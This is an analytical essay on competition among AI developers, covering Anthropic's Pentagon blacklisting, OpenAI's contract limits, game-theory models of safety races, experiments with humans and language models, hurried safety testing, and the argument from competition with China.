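OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. By May, at least seven companies had agreed to run AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The Pentagon could sign new suppliers faster than it could remove Anthropic. On 5 March it gave its offices 180 days, until about 1 September, to stop using Claude in their systems. It also had trouble doing without Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. In April news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had started using Mythos, and White House officials held talks with Amodei about working together. The officials would have had less reason to talk to a company they had just blacklisted if another company had offered an equal model.

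OpenAI published extracts from its contract, which it amended a few days after signing. The published terms allow use for "all lawful purposes" but include limits that resemble Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law |

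Anthropic's term on weapons is a prohibition, while OpenAI's refers to the government's own rules. The Pentagon's directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a system that complies with it could be allowed under OpenAI's contract and forbidden under Anthropic's. OpenAI replied to this criticism that its contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by changing its policy. But those rules were already weaker than a prohibition when OpenAI signed.

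The difference on surveillance is harder to judge. OpenAI's clause may cover tracking a single person as well as mass surveillance, but much depends on what "intentional" excludes. An agency that collects foreigners' messages, for example, will also pick up some from Americans.

OpenAI may have better means of enforcing its limits than Anthropic had. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve security-cleared staff. Claude's military version had a monitoring tool that recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". His company was a competitor that had just lost the work, and outsiders can't check either company's claims about classified systems.

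For an ordinary chatbot, q was again close to 1, though it was lower for Mythos. If OpenAI's limits hold, its work also does less harm than Anthropic's would have if Anthropic had accepted every lawful use. Anthropic's refusal would then have prevented some harm even though a rival replaced it within a day. Part of that benefit might come from the publicity, which made it awkward for OpenAI to sign without limits.

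### What refusing cost and gained

Anthropic stood to lose far more revenue from the blacklisting than from losing the contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average, which is about 0.15 percent of the company's annualised revenue in July 2026. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would have been at least ten times the contract's maximum value.

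More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. The March injunction limited the damage. The government later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and by late November the company had listed its shares. Neither fact shows that refusing was good for business, because demand for all the leading models was growing quickly.

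Anthropic gained some public sympathy. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the blacklisting, although the jump in downloads may not last. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over her company's deal. These actions suggest that some engineers care about these limits, as Google engineers did in 2018, but they don't show that Anthropic hired better people as a result.

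TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two less expected allies, also filed a brief on Anthropic's side. Both campaign against state AI rules, and their members have an interest in setting their own terms, whether a legislature or a customer threatens that freedom.

### What other suppliers will infer

Google lost a contract and possible future work when it withdrew, but the government didn't blacklist it. Anthropic's experience makes refusal look much riskier. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company would lose a $200 million contract by insisting on a limit. If it also sees a 10 percent chance of being blacklisted and losing another $3 billion, its expected loss rises to $500 million.

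Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point in October, in a brief asking the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. They wrote that "no company can make good on this commitment" to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the signatories had served under both parties, though several of the best known, such as Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, worked for Democratic presidents.

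Suppliers could also learn to object in private. Judge Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic for its public statements and might have quietly made a deal with it afterwards. A supplier that reads her ruling may decide to keep its limits but stop talking about them, and the public would then know less about how the military uses AI. Another could copy OpenAI and write its limits as references to existing law. A company with plenty of civilian customers might avoid the Pentagon, leaving the department with fewer good models to choose from.

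These two cases are a poor basis for predicting what happens when other suppliers refuse. Several American companies could provide similar software, which isn't true of submarine reactors. Both disputes also became public. A company that quietly decides not to bid leaves no record, so nobody can count how often the Pentagon fails to find a substitute. Because the systems are secret, estimates of the harm done by the replacements are mostly guesswork.

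Neither case tested what would happen if the leading developers refused together. They came close in February 2026, when Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company shared Anthropic's two red lines. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon the next day.

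## Whether racing makes developers cut safety

Google's and Anthropic's refusals concerned what a customer may do with a model. Competition may also affect how carefully a developer tests a model before releasing it. In a race to the bottom, each competitor cuts safety because the others do or might, and people who make the coordination claim often treat this as unavoidable. Game theory supports that view only under certain conditions. Experiments and the developers' own conduct add some evidence, but most of it can't separate the effect of competition from other causes.

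### The leader's choice in a winner-take-all race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

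A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If the winner's AI works, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds another team winning. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can do one of two things:

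- It can stay behind and get (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's safety level.
- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and get almost s − Δ.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader would like as much safety as possible, because a win is worth less to it if its AI is likely to fail. But if it goes above Δ/e, the second team has a reason to overtake. The leader therefore chooses

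s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If it chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. This would give the second team an expected payoff of just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it stayed behind. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The leader takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

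The leader cuts safety because it knows that the second team could act recklessly, even if that team never does.

The result also depends on how much the winner keeps. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the original model a promise by every team to give away part of the prize if it wins. Suppose the promise covers half the prize, and the teams consider the donations 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Losing then matters less, and enmity of 1 has the same effect as enmity of 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.56. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.36. In today's AI market, several developers earn billions of dollars at once, so coming second is much less bad than in the original model.

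### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 3.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 0 percent | 40 percent |
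| Only their own capability | 15 percent | 50 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 30 percent | 54 percent |

The first row shows the effect of extra teams most clearly. A team that knows nothing has a 1/n chance of winning against n − 1 similar rivals. If it cuts its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. The cut also makes its AI more dangerous, but this harms the team only if it would have won anyway, so the expected harm is ε/n. The expected gain and harm are equal when s = μ/(en). With more teams, each is less likely to win, so cutting safety does it less expected harm.

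More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. A leader that knows its rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut safety, whereas teams that can't tell who is ahead can't react to a close race. Armstrong and colleagues found some exceptions. When capability and enmity are both low, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability, adding more teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams then cut safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

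Later models give partly different results about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. One likely reason for the difference is that Armstrong's teams choose once and never learn what the others did, whereas firms that go slowly for years need to know whether their rival is still doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing can continue indefinitely if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high.

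*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also examines how the number of competitors affects safety. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed, and reaching AGI becomes more likely to cause a disaster. Above a certain number of firms, they race to reach AGI even though its expected value to them is negative.

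None of these models can predict the actual chance of a disaster. The percentages change a lot with e and μ, and nobody has measured either for OpenAI or Google.

### A race with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a longer contest in which teams work safely or unsafely in each round. Unsafe work is v times faster, but a team that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, so a strategy can spread without anyone working out that it is best.

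In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything the teams earn along the way. Suppose two safe teams each earn 1 per round on average. The table shows one team's earnings when v is 1.5 and p is 0.6.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Team works safely** | 1 | 0 |
| **Team works unsafely** | 2v(1 − p) = 1.2 | v(1 − p) = 0.6 |

If only one team is unsafe, it takes the whole prize. Two unsafe teams share the prize, but they reach it sooner than two safe teams would. With these numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Both teams choose to be unsafe, and each ends up with 0.6 instead of the 1 it would get if both were safe.

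Two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones if 1 > v(1 − p), that is, if p is above 1 − 1/v, or 0.33. Imitation favours safe work only if the two payoffs from safe work add up to more than the two from unsafe work. That requires 1 + 0 > 3v(1 − p), so p must be above 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78.

In the model, unsafe work spreads between about 0.33 and 0.78, even though both teams would earn more by working safely. Above that range, the risk of a setback is enough to make the teams work safely without a rule. Below it, the teams earn more collectively by working fast, so a rule enforcing safe work would leave them worse off.

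Between 0.67 and 0.78 the race is a stag hunt, so a team prefers to work safely if its rival does. Unsafe work still tends to spread, because a team that works safely gets nothing if its rival works unsafely.

With five teams, the range in which racing does harm runs from 0.33 to 0.94, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the others.

The results are quite different if the final prize is far away and teams depend on what they earn each round. In one of the paper's examples, two teams share an income of 4 per round, and safe work costs each of them 1. If nobody checks for unsafe work, a strategy of working safely until the rival stops doing so tends to displace always working unsafely once p is above 0.25. But two unsafe teams would earn more than two safe ones until p reaches 0.5, so by the model's accounting, teams are too cautious when p is between 0.25 and 0.5.

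Frontier developers have some features of both races. Anthropic already earns large sums although nobody has won a final prize, so its situation resembles the long race. A company that expects AI to take over AI research within two years may believe it is in the short race, and it will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

### Who bears the risk

Below the 0.33 threshold, work with a 30 percent chance of ruining the team that does it can be acceptable in the model, because only the teams' own earnings count there. A setback in the model hurts the team that took the risk and nobody outside the race.

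Suppose each unsafe team has a 0.2 chance of causing a setback (p = 0.2). Two unsafe teams then earn 1.2 each, 0.4 more in total than two safe teams, and cause 0.4 setbacks on average. If each setback does the public more than 1 unit of harm, the amount one safe team earns, the public loses more than the teams gain. Safe work is then better for society, even though p = 0.2 is well inside the range where speed is best in the model.

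The teams are also more careful because they bear the risk themselves. If a setback cost an unsafe team only half its earnings, because the courts couldn't make it pay for the rest of the harm, unsafe work would spread at every value of p, even if a setback were certain. The model therefore probably understates how often racing would lead real developers to risk other people's safety.

Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also hurts the rival. The short-race thresholds stayed the same, because a safe team with an unsafe rival gets almost nothing anyway. But this version still counts only harm to the competitors, not to the public.

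The results of both this model and Armstrong's also depend partly on the assumption that safety slows a developer down and wins it no customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) makes the opposite assumption about customers. In its model, a provider sells access to companies that bear costs when an AI model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among those companies generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This result is theoretical and concerns competition between buyers of AI, so it doesn't refute the claim that developers cut safety to beat each other. But it does show that the effect of competition on safety depends largely on who is competing and who bears the costs when something goes wrong.

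### People in a simulated race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

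The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner then risked losing everything they had earned. The chance of this was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe.

The prize was so large that a tiny lead was very valuable. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose safely would each earn 59 points. Even in the 90 percent group, a single unsafe choice carried only a 10 percent risk of losing everything, so if one of the two made one, that player would win the race and expect about 99 points. But if both players chose unsafely every time in that group, each would expect about 7 points.

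The researchers registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose safely more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. A simple comparison found a difference between this group and the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference, and it was not significant in the main regressions.

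The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants, and the findings about rivalry come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest finding is that players responded to their rivals' choices. In the fullest regression, for a player who had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. The effect was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had registered, where it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057).

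The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper takes its title from it. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing unsafely next by about a quarter. This estimate was barely significant when the regression controlled for the player's first choice in the game (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafely while their rival chose safely, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose unsafely again.

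The experiment also had no comparison group working without a rival, so it can't show that competition itself made anyone less careful. As in the 2019 model, the risk fell only on the player who took it. People who would gamble their own points may behave differently when strangers could get hurt. Executives, unlike the participants, also have lawyers, boards and employees who can object.

### Language models in the same game

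In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game. The table compares the models' choices with those of the human participants.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| Humans | 56 percent |
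| Three Gemini models | 73 to 83 percent |

On average, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafely about as often as people did. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it was of very little use in predicting what GPT-5.4-nano would do. Claude Sonnet 5's choices depended on the rival's last move about as much as people's did, but it chose unsafely less than half as often as they did.

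Instructions mattered much more than most features of the game. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

The models may also not have understood the game. The researchers checked this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model outside the seven compared. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated the expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

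Larger races did not clearly support the theory that more rivals mean less safety. GPT-5-nano chose unsafely 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs and the length of the prompt changed with the number of players, so these results are also weak evidence against the theory. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The findings are poor evidence about how people run companies, though they would matter more if companies let models make such decisions.

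### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

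This is what Armstrong's formula predicts, since leads had become much shorter by 2025, which made Δ smaller. But the comparison involves one company and two models. GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, and OpenAI now releases models more often, so each round of tests covers a smaller change.

Fewer days of testing also don't necessarily mean worse testing, because automation speeds up the search for known dangers. But it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought of. The strongest reason for concern in the *Financial Times* report is one tester's statement that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests.

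In 2025, several developers also released products before publishing the safety reports on them. OpenAI published its report on deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, about three weeks after releasing it. Google took about as long to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as an experimental release, and xAI took about six weeks for Grok 4. OpenAI published no separate report on GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul the year before.

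A developer can finish its tests on time and write them up late, so a late report doesn't prove that it skipped any. But a late report does prevent outsiders from checking the work before the public starts using the model. California's SB 53 now requires a report before release. If reports have become more punctual, the law may be the reason, so their timing is now a poor measure of competitive pressure.

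The law has also given critics a new way to challenge a release. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with such strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Even if the Midas Project is right, the case doesn't show why OpenAI left the safeguards out.

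Developers could make this much easier to study by publishing when testing of each model began and ended. Researchers could then compare a company's releases to see whether it tests for less time when a rival is close. Without those dates, they rely mostly on leaks, which tend to come from people unhappy with how a test went.

### Releases timed to rivals

There is better evidence that competition affects release dates. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. Sam Altman called the new competition invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Six days later OpenAI released deep research, one of the products whose safety report came out late. But Altman didn't say which releases he meant, and OpenAI at first offered deep research only to subscribers on its most expensive plan.

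In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on many tests, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. A senior executive said that the company had worked on the model for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason for the release date.

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to publish at the same time, and that Anthropic then moved its release 15 minutes earlier. Such a small change can affect the headlines, but it hardly reduces the time for safety tests.

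Some releases would fall close together even if developers ignored each other's schedules. Suppose four developers each release eight notable models a year on random dates. Any one release then has about a 37 percent chance of falling within three days of a rival's. A list of near-simultaneous launches is therefore weak evidence of racing unless someone also counts the launches that had no rival release around the same time.

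The most direct link between a release date and hurried safety tests comes from GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. *The Washington Post* later reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests into a week to meet its launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it didn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

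### What independent grades measure

Two non-profits that want stricter AI safety graded the leading developers in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development in 2023, asked a panel of experts to award letter grades. SaferAI scored how well each company manages risk.

| | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35 percent |
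| OpenAI | C+ | 33 percent |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20 percent |
| Meta | D | 22 percent |
| xAI | D | 18 percent |

The grades are low, and none of these companies scored above a D for its plans to prevent an AI from causing a catastrophe on the largest scale. Competition may leave too little time for safety, but the grades could also be low because nobody in the industry has ever known how to do the work. Neither grader could test this by comparing a company with the same company without rivals.

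Meta and xAI, which were mostly behind the leaders in 2025, got worse safety grades than Anthropic and OpenAI, as would be expected if falling behind makes a developer careless. But the grades could also reflect attitudes that are older than the companies' positions in the race. Anthropic's founders made safety part of the company's purpose, and Musk has often complained that other developers make their models too cautious. Google also had one of the strongest models in 2025, yet SaferAI ranked it below Meta.

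Both gradings rely heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes little about it will score badly. A developer may also score well for a good policy that it follows only loosely.

### Delays and safeguards despite competition

Developers have sometimes delayed a release or added safeguards when a simple version of the race theory would predict the opposite. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open language model in years to allow more safety tests, after an earlier delay for other reasons. Moonshot, a Chinese competitor, released a strong open model the same day. OpenAI released its model in August. OpenAI had an unusually good reason to wait, because it can't recall an open model once it's released.

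Two months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and against help with biological weapons. Its policy required these protections only for models above a certain level of danger. Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 had reached that level, but it adopted the protections anyway because it could no longer rule this out. They cost money and probably drove away some customers whose harmless questions the model refused, but they didn't require Anthropic to delay the launch. Both companies also paused some training or releases in 2026, when they had much more to lose by waiting.

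These cases show that a developer in a race can still be careful, but developers may be less careful than they would be without rivals. Rising safety doesn't settle the matter, because a company can add safeguards every year and still add fewer than it would have alone. The *Financial Times* report and Altman's promise to bring releases forward give some support to the idea that rivalry makes developers less careful, since people inside or close to OpenAI named competition as a reason for moving faster. But both concern OpenAI, and neither establishes that a model was more dangerous as a result.

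## The argument from competition with China

Even a developer that wants a slower race at home may doubt that China would slow down too. This is the national version of the replacement claim: if the United States holds back, China will get there first. Used against a particular rule, the argument has four steps:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. The rule would slow American developers enough to matter.
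3. China would not slow down as well.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than whatever the rule prevents.

The argument holds only if all four steps are true. If each step is 70 percent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true is 24 percent.

### Who makes the argument

President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws said that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win a race with the country's adversaries. Leading the Future, the super PAC network, made much the same argument about New York's RAISE Act. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted work.

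Companies have also used the argument against rules that have nothing to do with AI safety. Notes that Mark Zuckerberg brought to a Senate hearing in April 2018, which a photographer captured, included a suggested reply to calls to break up Facebook, that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Almost any rule burdens American companies to some degree, so the argument is useful only with an estimate of how much the rule would slow them down.

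The national version also differs from an arms dealer's excuse that someone else would make the sale anyway. A Chinese model doesn't replace an American one, and accident risks from the two add up, so American restraint would still remove the American share of the risk. Restraint might also change which country is ahead, so the argument depends heavily on the fourth step.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

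Most published measures compare closed models with open-weight ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports larger gaps for two skills. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

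| What the test measures | Date of estimate | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI's index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability, Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These lags measure the age of the closed model that an open model has matched. They don't predict how long the open model's developer will need to reach the frontier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

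These figures also don't measure a national lead exactly, because OpenAI and Google publish some open models and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed. But the strongest open models have mostly been Chinese, so the figures are a fair approximation. A single comparison from Epoch AI's data shows a similar gap. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, in November 2025. In January 2026 Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and put China's average lag since 2023 at seven months.

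These estimates are uncertain. The plausible range for Kimi K2.6's score is 148 to 159, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI released three days later. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, and an index can't include models that companies withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back advanced models in 2026, so the American lead may be larger than it looks.

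Chinese developers have kept up with American ones while using much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a tenth of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored only slightly lower than GPT-5 and came out less than six months later. But it is usually easier to repeat what others have shown to be possible, so this is weaker evidence that Chinese developers could take the lead.

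The first step of the argument is therefore broadly true. A lead of four to seven months is short enough to lose.

### How much of the lead a rule would use up

The second step of the argument fails for most of the rules that companies have opposed by citing China. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours does not delay any model. AEI's highest estimate for the first year of work under New York's law is about eighteen months of one employee's time, and these companies employ thousands of people.

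A rule requiring a month of tests before every release would matter more, and its effect would depend on whether the developer could keep working on its next model during the tests. If it could, each release would come a month later, and the lead in released models would shrink by one month in total. If all development had to stop, a developer that would have finished a new model every three months would need four, so it would progress at three-quarters of its old speed. If China kept up its own pace, the lead would then shrink by a quarter of a month every month.

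| Effect of a month of tests per model | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Next model's training continues | Falls to 3 months | Falls to 6 months |
| All development stops | Gone after 16 months | Gone after 28 months |

The argument from China is much stronger against repeated halts in development than against tests before release. No American state law requires either. Anthropic delayed training by six weeks in November 2026, about a third of a four-month lead, so the company evidently considered a delay of that length acceptable.

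The table may also overstate the loss, because it leaves out any effect of American releases on China's pace. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Nobody can copy a model this way before its release, so a delay would also slow any developers who rely on copying.

American companies have a better complaint about the thresholds in state frontier laws. These laws begin to apply at 10²⁶ training operations, about 17 times the estimate for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company could therefore sell a fairly capable model to the same American customers without any of the laws' duties. However, the threshold would also exempt an American model trained with the same amount of computation, and legislators could fix the problem by applying the laws according to what models can do.

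### China's own AI rules

Chinese developers already work under binding rules, some stricter than anything in American law. Measures that took effect on 15 August 2023 require a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service to the public. The technical standard behind these assessments, published in 2024, requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on forbidden subjects and no more than 5 percent of those it is supposed to answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and video.

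Getting regulatory approval in China takes time. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until it had approval at the end of August. That delay of more than five months is longer than the average lag in Epoch AI's May estimate, but approval may not explain all of it, because the early version was also unfinished. The regulator had still registered 346 services by March 2025, so the system hasn't closed the market.

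Much of this regulation exists to control political speech. The 2023 measures don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or for research, and those are the models that matter most if AI starts to automate AI research. China's guidance on losing control of AI and on the use of AI to make weapons is voluntary. An American company can therefore fairly say that China has no equivalent of California's law on catastrophic risk.

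The Chinese government does not always put speed first. It has been willing to delay its own companies because of a risk it cares about, in this case a risk to the Communist Party's control. This does not show whether it would also delay them for the risks that worry American safety researchers. On present evidence, the third step of the argument is plausible but unproven.

### What a Chinese lead would cost

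Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by a and raises the chance that China takes the lead by b. If D is the cost of the catastrophe and L is the cost of a Chinese lead, the rule is worth having, leaving aside its other costs, when

a × D > b × L

A rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by two points is worth having if a Chinese lead would be less than half as bad as the catastrophe.

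People who use the argument rarely say what they mean by a lead. If a Chinese model topped the benchmarks for two months, American companies would lose some sales and prestige. A lasting lead could be much worse, because it might give a one-party state better tools for surveillance, censorship and war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

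The argument is strongest if AI will soon do most AI research. A lead of a few months could then grow until the leading country had a military advantage that no rival could overcome. If so, even a short delay might decide which country wins, and anyone who prefers democracy to one-party rule has reason to want the United States to be first.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also make it self-defeating. If the winner will gain a decisive advantage, the country about to lose has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. A country in a hurry is more likely to lose control of what it builds. Even if it keeps control, the few people who command such a system might no longer need voters or courts, so the winner could lose the democracy it was trying to protect. Katzke and Futerman conclude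 that both countries would prefer joint restraint if each trusted the other, which makes the race a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The best reply to the argument against racing is that the rival countries don't trust each other. Even when a race is worse for everyone, racing can be the safer choice for a country that can't tell whether its rival has stopped. The argument is also weaker if AI gives the leader a large military advantage but not a decisive one, because the losing side would have less reason to attack and a lead would still be worth having.

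If AI is powerful enough for a lead of a few months to decide the future, a careless American developer could do enormous damage, so both L and D are large. Defenders of racing are inconsistent if they assume that superintelligence is near when discussing China but distant when discussing safety rules.

### Selling chips to China

Nvidia and Anthropic both cite competition with China, but Nvidia opposes controls on chip exports while Anthropic supports them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI processors since October 2022. Nvidia argues that Chinese rivals such as Huawei will take the sales it loses and use the money to improve. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent.

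Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He thinks a shortage of chips in China would lengthen America's lead and give American developers more time to work on safety. On this view, competition with China is a good reason for export controls, which in turn reduce the risk that other regulation would let China catch up.

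Each company's position suits its commercial interests. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and buys very large amounts of computing power.

The effect of a chip ban depends largely on how many chips Chinese factories can make. If they already sell everything they produce, imported Nvidia chips add to China's total computing power, and a ban removes that addition. Over several years, a ban also guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers and practice. Anthropic's argument is therefore better for the next year or two, and Nvidia's is better for the longer run. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump made the long-run case on 20 November, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". He also said he would accept selling China no chips at all. According to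 Asia Times, Chinese commentators likewise expect further curbs to push their companies towards self-sufficiency.

Sales of Nvidia's H200 have so far given neither side much support. It is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, but they have ordered few, according to Bessent, as reported by AsiaOne. He thinks they are trying to build their own supply and are "probably many years behind". Permission to buy American chips hasn't kept Chinese companies dependent on them, as Nvidia hoped it would. But so few orders also add little to China's computing power, so allowing the sales has done less harm than opponents feared.

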